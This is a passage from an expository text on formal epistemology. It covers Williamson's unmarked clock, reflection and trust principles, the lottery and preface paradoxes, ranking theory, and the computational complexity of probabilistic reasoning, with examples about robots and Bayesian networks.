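| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 |

When the hand is at 17, H is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, so the agent is certain of H and, in this model, knows it. But the agent would be certain of H only if the hand were at 17, and it gives that position a probability of 1/3. It therefore gives a probability of only 1/3 to the statement that its evidence makes H certain. The agent knows H but does not know that it knows H (K H is true and K K H is false), so positive introspection fails.

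Negative introspection fails too. When the hand is at 17, the agent does not know that it is at 17, 18 or 19. If the hand were at 18, the agent would know this. Since the agent cannot rule out 18, it does not know that it doesn't know.

Unlike the rooms of the flat, the positions on the clock do not fall into separate groups. The agent cannot tell 17 from 18 or 18 from 19, but it can tell 17 from 19. If positions it cannot tell apart had to share a group, then 17, 18, 19 and eventually the whole dial would be in one group, and the agent would learn nothing by looking.

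A finer dial makes the result more extreme. If the agent can place the hand only to within h positions, its range contains 2h + 1 positions, and the probability that it knows the hand is in that range is 1/(2h + 1). For h = 10, this is below 5%. The agent can know that the probability is this low, because the probability is no higher at any position on the dial.

Williamson considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. A stricter standard for knowledge does not help, because it only widens the range. An agent might also be unsure how good its eyesight is. Williamson argues that, if its margin of error is equally likely to be smaller or larger than it thinks, the probability that it knows the strongest thing it knows about the hand is still at most one half. The agent in the model is logically omniscient, so poor reasoning does not explain the failure of introspection.

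### Rational Reflection

The agent at 17 is certain of H but thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its evidence supports a degree of belief of only 2/3. It therefore regards its degree of belief as certainly not too low and probably too high. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, compares it with Pangloss, an optimist who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed but admits to being often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident about them. Pangloss seems irrational, and the question is whether the clock agent is irrational for the same reason.

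A principle called Rational Reflection implies that it is. Let P be the agent's degrees of belief, and let R be the degrees of belief that its evidence supports, whatever they are. For any particular set of degrees of belief Q that might be the right one,

P(A | R = Q) = Q(A).

An agent that is certain what it should believe must believe it, and an agent that is unsure must average the degrees of belief that might be right, weighting each by the probability it gives to that one being right. If it thinks 70% and 90% are equally likely to be the right degree of belief in rain, its own degree of belief should be 80%. For the clock agent, the average for H is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.78. But H is true at every position the agent considers possible, so the probability axioms require a degree of belief of 1.

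The conflict also arises outside the clock example, as Elga proves by letting A be the statement "R = Q". The left side is then the probability of R = Q given R = Q, which is 1, so Q must assign probability 1 to the statement that Q is the right set. Rational Reflection therefore allows an agent to be unsure which degrees of belief are right only if every candidate assigns probability 1 to being the right one. The clock agent's candidates don't meet this condition, since each assigns a probability of 1/3 to its own position.

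Williamson proves a closely related result for models with finitely many possible worlds, each with positive weight, in which the agent never rules out the true world. In these models, a reflection principle of this kind holds exactly when the worlds form separate groups. Rational Reflection is therefore about as demanding as the two introspection principles together.

Bas van Fraassen (1984) proposed an older principle with a similar form: an agent's degree of belief in a claim today, conditional on that degree being x tomorrow, should be x. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, notes that this makes sense only if the agent expects to be better informed tomorrow, and not if it expects to forget things or get drunk. For the second case, Spohn adds a mirror-image principle in which the agent defers to its earlier self. Rational Reflection concerns the present, so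 it still applies when the agent expects its memory to fail.

### Elga's amended principle

Elga thinks it would be desperate to insist that the clock agent must be certain what to believe, and adds the case of a pilot warned that thin air may be impairing their thinking. Elga changes the principle instead:

P(A | R = Q) = Q(A | R = Q).

The reason for the change is that "R = Q" is itself information. Elga imagines a panel of possible experts, one called Sherlock. If you learn that Sherlock is the true expert, you know something Sherlock may not know, so you should adopt the opinions Sherlock would have after learning it too. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, traces the mistake to an ambiguity between learning that your degree of belief should have been r before you learned this fact and learning that it should be r now.

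The amended principle lets the clock agent stay certain of H. If the agent learns that the right degrees of belief are those for position 18, it learns that the hand is at 18, so H is true. Learning that 2/3 was the right degree of belief in H would also prove H, because 2/3 is right only at 16 and 18. Pangloss's case is different, because nothing about peace talks makes "the right degree of belief is 66%" strong evidence that they will succeed. If Pangloss learns that 66% is right, his confidence in their success should fall to about 66%.

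### Trust

The same clock shows a weakness in the amended principle. Suppose the agent bets on whether the hand is at an even or an odd position. When the hand is at 17, two of the agent's three possible positions are even, so its evidence favours "even" and it loses. At 18, two of the three are odd, and it loses again. Its evidence favours the wrong answer at every position on the dial. Elga's principle permits this because an agent that learns which degrees of belief are right also learns where the hand is.

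Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that no theory of rational belief should allow an agent to be certain that following its evidence will mislead it, and notes that natural versions of the clock model do allow this. Dorst proposes a principle between Elga's and the original. Its simplest form, Simple Trust, is

P(A | R(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the agent learns that its evidence supports at least 70% confidence in rain, it should be at least 70% confident. Learning a lower bound can only count in favor of rain, whereas learning an exact value can count against it, so the bound gives the agent no reason to be less than 70% confident. Likewise, if the agent learns that the right degree of belief is at most t, its confidence should not exceed t. The full principle, Trust, extends this to conditional probabilities.

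Trust allows some uncertainty about what to believe. Suppose a robot tests its camera. If the camera works, the test proves it. If the camera is broken, the robot cannot tell and gives each possibility a probability of one half. A robot with a broken camera then fails negative introspection, because it doesn't know that the camera works but can't rule out that it does know this. It still satisfies Trust. If it learns that its evidence supports certainty that the camera works, it becomes certain, and if it learns that its evidence gives this a probability of at most one half, it concludes that the camera is broken.

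Trust requires positive introspection about certainty, so it rules out Williamson's clock. If the agent learned that the right degree of belief in H is at most 2/3, it would know that the hand is at 16 or 18 and would still be certain of H. Giving the middle position more weight than its neighbours can solve the problem with even and odd positions, but not this one.

Dorst's main argument for Trust starts from the claim that an agent should prefer acting on its evidence to ignoring it, if it can use the evidence without giving anything up. Dorst showed that this preference requires Trust, and conjectured that Trust also guarantees it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with three worlds. An agent assigns them probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and can take a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third.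 The agent expects to lose 0.26 on the bet. An expert has different probabilities in each world, but expects to gain from the bet in all three. The agent would therefore rather not let the expert decide, even though it satisfies Trust towards the expert.

Dorst and colleagues' replacement, Total Trust, applies to estimates of any quantity as well as to probabilities. If the agent learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, its own estimate should be at least t. They prove that an agent satisfies Total Trust exactly when it would let the expert make any decision on its behalf. They also prove that an agent satisfies Total Trust exactly when it expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own by every accuracy measure in a broad class.

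Schechter points out that Rational Reflection, Elga's principle and Simple Trust all imply that if an agent learns its degree of belief in A should have been 0, its degree of belief in A should now be 0. Even this implication causes trouble for sentences that refer to their own probability, a problem that also motivates the probabilistic reflection principle.

### The defence of introspection

The clock example and Trust cannot both be right about rational belief. Williamson and those who agree with him accept that an agent's degrees of belief can be rational even if the agent thinks they probably aren't. Dorst lists others, including Declan Smithies and Michael Titelbaum, who hold that a rational agent must be certain what it should believe, and so that something must be wrong with the clock example.

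The agent's range is always centred exactly on the true position. This is suspicious, because an agent that could tell which range it had could work out the exact time by taking the middle. The model therefore works only if the agent cannot tell what its own evidence is.

By contrast, the sensors that Bacchus and colleagues describe have ranges centred on the reading. If the error is at most one position, a reading of 18 gives the range 17 to 19, wherever in that range the hand is. A possible world must then specify both the reading and the position, and all worlds with the same reading form one group, so both introspection principles hold however inaccurate the sensor is. McCutcheon (2018) also appeals to the nature of the errors, arguing in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* that ideal agents make only random errors and that objections to Rational Reflection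 based on the clock overlook this.

Williamson replies that the viewer has only inexact knowledge of how the clock looks, because two positions of the hand may look different to the viewer even though the viewer cannot tell the two appearances apart. Adding appearances to the model would then move the problem from the hand's position to its appearance.

The reply is persuasive for a person judging a clock by eye, but much less so for a robot that stores each reading as a number and can retrieve it without error. Such a robot can be certain of the number it reasons from, even if it is wrong about the position of the hand or the quality of its sensor.

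## Which rules of inference fail when knowledge is replaced by high probability?

A robot with a noisy sensor rarely becomes certain of anything, so it knows very little if knowledge requires certainty. It can still believe a great deal under threshold belief, which requires only that a statement's probability exceed a fixed number c below 1. However, some rules of the logic of knowledge fail for threshold belief.

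| Rule | Does it hold for threshold belief? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | Yes | Every theorem has probability 1 |
| Truth axiom | No | A very probable statement can be false |
| Never believing both A and ¬A | Yes, if c is at least 1/2 | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Positive and negative introspection | Yes, if the agent is certain of its own degrees of belief | It is then certain whether it believes A |
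| Conjunction: whoever believes A and believes B also believes "A and B" | No | "A and B" can be less probable than either |
| Distribution axiom | No | B can be less probable than both A and "if A then B" |
| Weak distribution: if "if A then B" is a theorem, whoever believes A also believes B | Yes | B is at least as probable as A |

The failure of the truth axiom matters little, since ordinary logics of belief drop it too. Conjunction and distribution are more serious losses because an agent uses them to combine its beliefs.

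### Conjunction

After the lost robot heard a hum, it assigned probability 0.72 to being in the kitchen, 0.20 to the pantry, 0.06 to the bedroom and 0.02 to the closet. Suppose the threshold for belief, c, is 0.75. The robot believes that the floor is tiled (0.92), and it also believes that there is a window (0.78). But only the kitchen has both, so the robot does not believe the conjunction, that the floor is tiled and there is a window (0.72).

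Henry Kyburg published a more striking example, the lottery paradox, in 1961. In *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, Spohn dates a new stage of formal epistemology from it. In the version in Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* (2024), a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so an agent with c = 0.99 believes of each ticket that it will lose. If the agent could conjoin these beliefs, it would believe that every ticket will lose, which it knows to be false. Raising c does not help, because any lottery with more than 1/(1 − c) tickets produces the same result. For c = 0.9999, the lottery needs at least 10,001 tickets.

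David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is about an author who believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each with probability 0.995. The probability that they are all true is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007. With a belief threshold of c = 0.99, the author believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false. Unlike the lottery beliefs, the author's claims could all be true, and the author has good evidence for each one.

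Silva notes that a common response to both paradoxes is to give up the conjunction rule. If twelve independent claims each have probability 0.9, the chance that all are true is only 0.28, and it is hard to see why anyone should believe a conjunction that is much more likely false than true. Even without the rule, some philosophers object to threshold belief because they hold that statistics alone never justify a belief. On their view, someone who has seen only the odds should not believe that a particular ticket will lose, however large the lottery.

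### The distribution axiom

An agent with threshold beliefs in A and in "if A then B" may give B a probability below c. The statement A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, and the loss follows in three steps:

1. If P(A → B) is above c, then P(A ∧ ¬B) is below 1 − c.
2. P(A ∧ B) equals P(A) − P(A ∧ ¬B). If P(A) is also above c, then P(A ∧ B) is above c − (1 − c), which is 2c − 1.
3. B is true whenever A ∧ B is true, so P(B) is above 2c − 1.

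If two premises each have probability above 0.9, the conclusion is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8. In the flat, "if the floor is tiled, this is the kitchen" is false only in the pantry, so its probability is 0.80. The probability that the floor is tiled is 0.92, and the probability that this is the kitchen is 0.92 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.72. With a belief threshold of c = 0.75, the robot believes both premises but not the conclusion.

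The losses add up over a chain of inferences. If the agent gives more than 0.9 to a starting premise and to each conditional in the chain, the lower bound on the conclusion's probability falls to 0.8 after one step, 0.7 after two, and 0 after nine. The standard proof of Löb's theorem uses the distribution axiom, so it does not carry over directly to threshold belief.

Weak distribution has no such cost, so a chain of proved implications can be as long as the agent likes.

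Given weak distribution, the conjunction rule and the distribution axiom either both hold or both fail. "A and (if A then B)" provably implies B, so an agent that could always conjoin its beliefs would also satisfy the distribution axiom. The agent can still reason from several premises if their conjunction has a probability above c.

A threshold believer is still logically omniscient about the consequences of each single belief, though not about those of several beliefs together.

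### Adams's bound

The 2c − 1 result is a special case of a theorem that Patrick Suppes published in 1966 and Ernest Adams later made the basis of a probability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines the uncertainty of A as 1 − P(A) and states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

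| Premises, each with probability 0.99 | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all premises are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. The lottery is an example, because exactly one of the statements "this ticket will lose" is false. At the other extreme, if the premises were always true or false together, 100 of them would support the conclusion as well as one would.

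Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, also state a partial converse. If the argument depends on every premise, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. If each premise has an uncertainty of ε, an agent therefore has no guarantee that the conclusion's probability is above 0 once the argument needs 1/ε premises.

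Redundant premises improve the guarantee. In Adams and Levine's example, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people which party they support, and 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties sum to 10, which gives no useful guarantee. "At least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports among the 629 is 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.79, however the errors are related.

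If the errors were independent, the probability of 30 or more would be less than one in a billion. Adams and Levine treat independence as an inductive assumption that needs evidence rather than something that follows from logic. They call some valid arguments "deceptively deductive" because the premises make the conclusion probable only if the premises' errors are independent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments that obey Adams's bound for every assignment of probabilities are exactly the valid arguments of classical propositional logic. If the premises of such an argument are probable enough, its conclusion is as close to probability 1 as one likes. Rules fail under threshold belief because the conclusion must meet the same threshold as the premises. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, accordingly treats conjunction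 as a "lossy" rule, which an agent can still use if it allows for the loss.

### Locality and detachment

The bounds so far apply to an agent with one fixed set of probabilities. Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) points out another difference that arises when the agent learns more.

In classical logic, an agent that knows A and "if A then B" can infer B whatever else it knows. Pearl called this property locality. The agent can also use B afterwards without remembering how it derived it, a property called detachment. Neither property holds for a rule such as "if A, then B has probability 0.9".

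An agent cannot apply a rule such as "if the grass is wet, rain has probability 0.68" without considering what else it knows. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, a sprinkler independently runs on 20% of nights, and the grass is wet in the morning exactly when at least one of these happened. The probability of wet grass is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so an agent that sees wet grass should give rain a probability of 0.30/0.44, or about 0.68. If it then learns that the sprinkler ran, the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain, and the probability returns to 0.30.

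Detachment fails in the same example. An agent that knows only that the sprinkler ran can infer with certainty that the grass is wet. If it then applied the rule about wet grass without considering how it had reached that conclusion, it would give rain a probability of 0.68, but the correct probability is still 0.30.

A probabilistic agent must therefore condition on everything relevant that it knows, which is one reason why computing with probabilities can take so long.

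### Certainty as the standard for belief

Richard Jeffrey responded to the lottery paradox by dropping the notion of belief and working only with probabilities. Spohn admires the simplicity of this but finds it incredible that talk of belief is merely confused or superfluous. Anyone who keeps belief and also wants it to be closed, so that the agent believes whatever follows from all its beliefs together, has to give up something else.

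The simplest way to restore the distribution axiom is to count only probability 1 as belief. The axiom then holds because if two statements each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. But an agent with noisy sensors would then believe very little about its surroundings. If it raised probable statements to probability 1 so that it could believe them, it could never lose those beliefs through conditionalization, because P(A | E) is 1 whenever P(A) is 1 and P(E) is above zero. It would also have to bet on those statements at any odds.

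Isaac Levi developed a theory in which an agent can give up beliefs it is certain of. In Spohn's account of it, an agent's full beliefs determine which possibilities it takes seriously, and only those have probabilities. To decide what to add to its full beliefs, the agent weighs the risk of error against the value of information. It rejects a possibility h when P(h) < q × M(h), where q is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's boldness. The values M(h) sum to 1 over the possibilities, and a larger M(h) means the agent gains more information by rejecting h.

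If the robot considers all four rooms equally informative, M is 0.25 for each. With q = 0.5, it rejects every room whose probability is below 0.125, which leaves the kitchen and the pantry, so it fully believes that the floor is tiled. With q = 1, it also rejects the pantry and fully believes that it is in the kitchen. In the lottery, each ticket's probability of winning and its M are both 1/1,000, so the agent never rejects the possibility that a given ticket will win.

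The paradox disappears, but the bold robot now treats a conclusion with probability 0.72 as beyond doubt. It also needs a separate theory of when to withdraw full beliefs, and someone has to choose q and M.

### Stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), tries to combine ordinary probabilities with beliefs that are closed under logical consequence, without requiring those beliefs to be certain. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds of some set W, so its beliefs are closed. In the basic version of the theory, W must be stable, meaning that its probability stays above 1/2 if the agent learns anything compatible with W. When there are finitely many worlds, each with positive probability, W is stable exactly when each world in W is more probable than all the worlds outside W combined.

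The set containing the kitchen and the pantry passes this test, because the pantry's probability of 0.20 exceeds the 0.08 left outside the set. If the robot chooses this set, it believes exactly the statements with a probability of at least 0.92. This is threshold belief with a threshold chosen to fit the probabilities, and whenever the robot believes two statements, it also believes their conjunction. The kitchen alone also passes, since 0.72 exceeds 0.28.

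In the lottery, the only stable set contains all 1,000 outcomes. Leaving out even one would exclude a probability of 1/1,000, and no remaining outcome has a higher probability than that. The agent therefore does not believe that any particular ticket will lose, which many people find acceptable. The result for the preface is harder to accept. If the possible worlds are all the combinations of true and false claims, the strongest thing the author can believe is that at least one of the 1,000 claims is true. The author cannot believe any individual claim, although each has a probability of 0.995.

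Stable belief also depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone rolls a fair die in another building and the robot includes the result in its description of each world. Each room splits into six worlds, and the most probable of these has probability 0.12. No set of worlds smaller than the whole is stable any more, so the robot loses its belief that the floor is tiled, even though the die has nothing to do with the floor and the probability of tiles is still 0.92.

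### Ranking functions

Spohn's own solution keeps the theories of belief and probability separate. A ranking function gives each world a whole number that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it, and at least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true, and the agent believes A when ¬A has a rank above 0. Ma and colleagues' robot, which never discards a world, uses numbers in much the same way.

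Suppose the lost robot ranks the kitchen 0, the pantry 1, the bedroom 2 and the closet 3. "The floor is not tiled" has rank 2, so the robot believes with firmness 2 that the floor is tiled. "There is no window" has rank 1, so it believes with firmness 1 that there is a window. The denial of "the floor is tiled and there is a window" has the lower of these two ranks, 1, so the robot believes the conjunction as firmly as its weaker part. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, point out that beliefs remain consistent and closed even if belief requires a firmness above a threshold greater than 0.

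The conditional rank of B given A is the rank of A ∧ B minus the rank of A. Kern-Isberner and colleagues illustrate this with an animal called Tweetie.

| Tweetie is | Rank if it can fly | Rank if it cannot fly |
|---|---|---|
| A bird but not a penguin | 0 | 2 |
| A bird and a penguin | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A penguin but not a bird | 11 | 8 |

The agent starts with no opinion about whether Tweetie is a bird or can fly. Given that Tweetie is a bird, "cannot fly" has rank 1, so the agent believes that Tweetie can fly. Given that Tweetie is a penguin, "can fly" has rank 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent believes that Tweetie cannot. If the agent learns first that Tweetie is a bird and then that Tweetie is a penguin, it changes its mind about flying, and its beliefs are closed at every stage.

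In *Ranking Theory*, Huber explains the rank of a disbelieved statement as the number of independent, barely reliable sources that would have to assert it before the agent stopped disbelieving it.

A drawback of ranking theory is that risks never add up. A conjunction of 1,000 beliefs of firmness 1 still has firmness 1, so an author who believes every claim in a book must also believe that the book has no mistakes. In the lottery, an agent that treats all the tickets alike has to suspend judgement about whether each one will lose. Ranks also do not provide betting odds or expected values, so an agent that has to weigh risks still needs probabilities. Spohn gives no simple rule connecting ranks to probabilities. Ranking theory also still assumes logical omniscience, since Huber's ideal agents believe every logical truth.

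### Default rules

In his other approach, Adams interprets a rule of the form "if A, then normally B" as the claim that P(B | A) is close to 1. For example, "birds fly" means that P(flies | bird) is close to 1. A set of such rules entails another if making their probabilities close enough to 1 guarantees that the new rule's probability is as close to 1 as we like.

An agent can combine the conclusions of rules that share a condition. "Birds fly" and "birds have feathers" entail "birds fly and have feathers", because if the probabilities of exceptions to the two rules both approach zero, so does their sum. But the agent cannot always chain rules. "Penguins are birds" and "birds fly" do not entail "penguins fly", because penguins may be so rare among birds that they hardly affect the probability that a bird flies.

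These rules are closely related to ranking functions. If worlds of rank 0, 1 and 2 have weights proportional to 1, ε and ε², and ε is tiny, the largest weight dominates any sum. Adding probabilities then works like taking the lowest rank, and multiplying them works like adding ranks. Kern-Isberner and colleagues use the same translation to explain why so much of probability theory has a counterpart in ranking theory, but they deny that ranks are really probabilities.

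The guarantee applies only in the limit, as the premises' probabilities approach 1. A rule that is right 95% of the time is useful in practice, but Adams's bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion of an argument that needs 20 premises, each with probability 0.95. The lottery does not fit this framework because at least one of the 1,000 tickets must have a winning probability of 1/1,000 or more, so the statements that each ticket will lose cannot all be arbitrarily close to certain.

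This kind of entailment also supports few conclusions. "Birds fly" does not entail "red birds fly", because red birds could be exceptions, as penguins are. To conclude that red birds fly, the agent must assume that colour makes no difference to flight, and it needs evidence for that assumption, just as it needs evidence that errors in a survey are independent.

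## How much harder is it to compute with probabilities than with logic?

A logical agent can apply a rule without checking what else it knows, whereas a probabilistic agent has to take everything relevant into account. Despite this extra requirement, some probabilistic problems are no harder than their logical counterparts, though others have no algorithm at all.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The table lists the main classes.

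| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems where a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given a suitable certificate |
| ∃R | Problems that amount to asking whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
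| PSPACE | Problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXPTIME | Problems that a program can solve in exponential time |
| #P | Problems of counting how many certificates an NP problem has |

A problem is hard for a class if a fast program can translate any problem in the class into it, and complete if it is also in the class. Each of the first five classes contains the ones above it. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard note in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) that it is an open problem whether ∃R is strictly larger than NP, or PSPACE strictly larger than ∃R. Most researchers expect that NP and PSPACE differ.

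### Satisfiability

A set of statements is satisfiable if they can all be true together. A conclusion follows from premises exactly when the premises and the conclusion's negation are not satisfiable together. Deciding satisfiability in propositional logic is NP-complete, and the certificate that a set is satisfiable is a single possible world where all its statements are true.

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* that the same problem is also NP-complete for statements such as P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1, joined by "and", "or" and "not". These statements are satisfiable if some assignment of weights to possible worlds makes them all true. The problem looks much harder for these statements because 30 yes-or-no variables give about a billion possible worlds, and a certificate that listed a weight for each would be far too long.

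This is because, if the constraints can be satisfied, a few worlds are always enough to satisfy them. The lost robot gave the kitchen 0.4, the pantry 0.2, the bedroom 0.3 and the closet 0.1. Suppose we require only that a tiled floor has probability 0.6, that a window has probability 0.7, and that the weights add up to 1. We can add 0.2 each to the kitchen and the closet and take 0.2 each from the pantry and the bedroom. All three totals stay the same, but the pantry now has weight 0, so three worlds are enough to satisfy the three constraints.

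The same step works whenever the worlds with positive weight outnumber the constraints. We can always shift weight among these worlds, leaving every total unchanged, until one world's weight reaches 0. A lemma in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* states the general result that if r linear constraints have a solution in non-negative numbers, they have one with at most r positive numbers, each short enough to write down. A certificate can therefore list only the few worlds with positive weight, along with their weights.

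Probabilistic satisfiability is also at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because A is satisfiable exactly when "P(A) > 0" is satisfiable. *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* shows that the problem remains NP-complete when an agent has a set of probability assignments rather than one, as when a designer is unsure which assignment is right.

Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that satisfiability in S5, the logic of knowledge, is also NP-complete. A satisfiable formula with m uses of the knowledge operator K needs at most m + 1 worlds, the real world and one counterexample to each false claim of knowledge.

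Computation becomes harder if an agent can be unsure of its own degrees of belief, as in the example of the unmarked clock. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2017) proves that satisfiability is PSPACE-hard for a logic of this kind. The proof starts from D, the logic of belief KD45 without its two introspection axioms, and replaces "the agent believes" with "has probability 1". Satisfiability in D is already PSPACE-hard, so in this case the added difficulty comes from the lack of introspection rather than from probability.

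### Products of probabilities

Linear constraints often leave a wide range of possible answers. If we know only that a tiled floor has probability 0.6 and a window has probability 0.7, the probability of the kitchen can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. If we also assume that floors and windows are independent, it must be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Satisfiability is harder when constraints multiply probabilities together. Independence requires such products, since it means that P(A ∧ B) = P(A) × P(B), and so does a comparison between two conditional probabilities. A fixed bound on a conditional probability does not, because P(A | B) ≥ 0.9 is equivalent to P(A ∧ B) ≥ 0.9 × P(B) when P(B) is above zero.

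Mossé and colleagues give two conditions that together force a probability to be irrational. If "A and B" is as probable as its negation, then P(A ∧ B) = 1/2. If also P(A | B) = P(B), then P(B)² = 1/2, so P(B) = 1/√2. A few worlds are still enough when the constraints contain products, but the weights of those worlds may have no short description.

Fagin and colleagues showed that satisfiability with products is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Mossé and colleagues later proved that it is ∃R-complete, even if the language allows only comparisons between conditional probabilities.

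The language can also include a symbol for sums over every combination of some variables' values, so one line can stand for a billion terms. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) proves that satisfiability with products and such sums is complete for succ-∃R, an exponentially larger counterpart of ∃R. Part of this increase in complexity comes from the shorter notation, since complexity is measured relative to the length of the input.

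### Computing a probability from a network

An agent usually has particular probabilities and wants to calculate another from them, rather than check whether any probabilities fit a set of constraints. It can store them in a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable needs only a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. In the sprinkler example, rain and the sprinkler are the parents of wet grass.

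Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ possible worlds, so a full table of their probabilities needs about a billion numbers. In a Bayesian network where each variable has at most three parents, each variable's table needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, so the whole network needs at most 240. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, which adds up 2 to the power of the number of parents for every variable.

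The agent finds the weight of a world by multiplying one entry from each table, but it may have to add up the weights of half a billion worlds to find the probability of a single variable. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that finding this probability is NP-hard, by showing that a network can represent any propositional formula.

For the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)", the network has a variable for each letter, with no parents and probability 1/2 of being true. Two more variables represent "A or B" and "B or C", and a final variable, with these two as its parents, represents the whole formula. The probability tables for these last three variables contain only 0s and 1s. Five of the eight combinations of A, B and C make the formula true, so the final variable has probability 5/8 of being true. In general, this probability is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

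Multiplying the probability by the number of combinations also gives the number that make the formula true, here 5/8 × 8 = 5, so exact inference is #P-hard as well as NP-hard. Counting can be hard even when satisfiability is trivial. A formula that joins pairs such as "A or B" with "and" and never uses "not" is true when every letter is true, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the combinations that satisfy such formulas is #P-complete. Dan Roth (1996) showed that even approximating the count to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

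This does not conflict with the result of Fagin and colleagues. In their problem, we can choose any weights that fit the constraints, so we can make them zero for almost every world. A network fixes the weights, and often gives every world a nonzero weight.

Finding the best explanation of some evidence is harder still. The agent looks for values of certain variables whose joint probability with the evidence is above a given bound. Bläser and colleagues note that this problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose certificates a program can check in polynomial time if it can get answers to counting questions.

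### Approximate answers and easier networks

An agent rarely needs an exact probability. If it hasn't observed any of the variables, it can estimate a probability by simulation, drawing each variable's value at random given the values of its parents. Ten thousand runs are usually enough to estimate the probability that a variable has a particular value to within 0.01, however many variables there are.

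Evidence makes it harder to estimate probabilities by sampling, because the agent has to discard every run that conflicts with the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of one in a billion, the agent keeps about one run in a billion. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard, so no general method can do it efficiently unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently.

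To see why, suppose a program could make such estimates, and an agent runs it on the network for a satisfiable formula. The program estimates the probability that A is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying combination makes A false. Otherwise the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying combination makes A true. The agent gives A that value, adds it to the evidence and does the same for B. After one estimate for each letter, it has a combination that satisfies the formula.

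Computing probabilities is much easier in some networks. In a chain of 30 variables, where each depends only on the one before, the agent can calculate the probabilities of the second variable from those of the first, and so on. This takes a few multiplications per step instead of a sum over half a billion worlds. A similar method works in any network with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

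For other networks, the time depends on treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter (1988) described a method whose running time grows exponentially with the width it works with, but linearly with the number of variables if that width stays fixed. Low treewidth also makes propositional satisfiability easy. Restricting the form of the statements helps logic more than probability, as Valiant's formulas show.

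Dagum and Luby (1997) found another exception. A randomized program can approximate conditional probabilities in polynomial time if no table entry is too close to 0 and there are only a few pieces of evidence. A sensor model that gives every reading some likelihood in every world therefore helps an agent compute as well as recover from errors.

### Statements about all objects

First-order logic adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. No program can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is valid, meaning true in every model. But a program can list all the valid sentences by listing all proofs, so it will eventually confirm any valid sentence.

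Probability can enter first-order logic in two ways. Type 1 puts probabilities on objects, as in "a randomly chosen bird probably flies". Type 2 puts them on possible worlds, as in "Tweety probably flies". Halpern notes in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* that neither has a complete set of axioms in general, so no program can list exactly the valid sentences.

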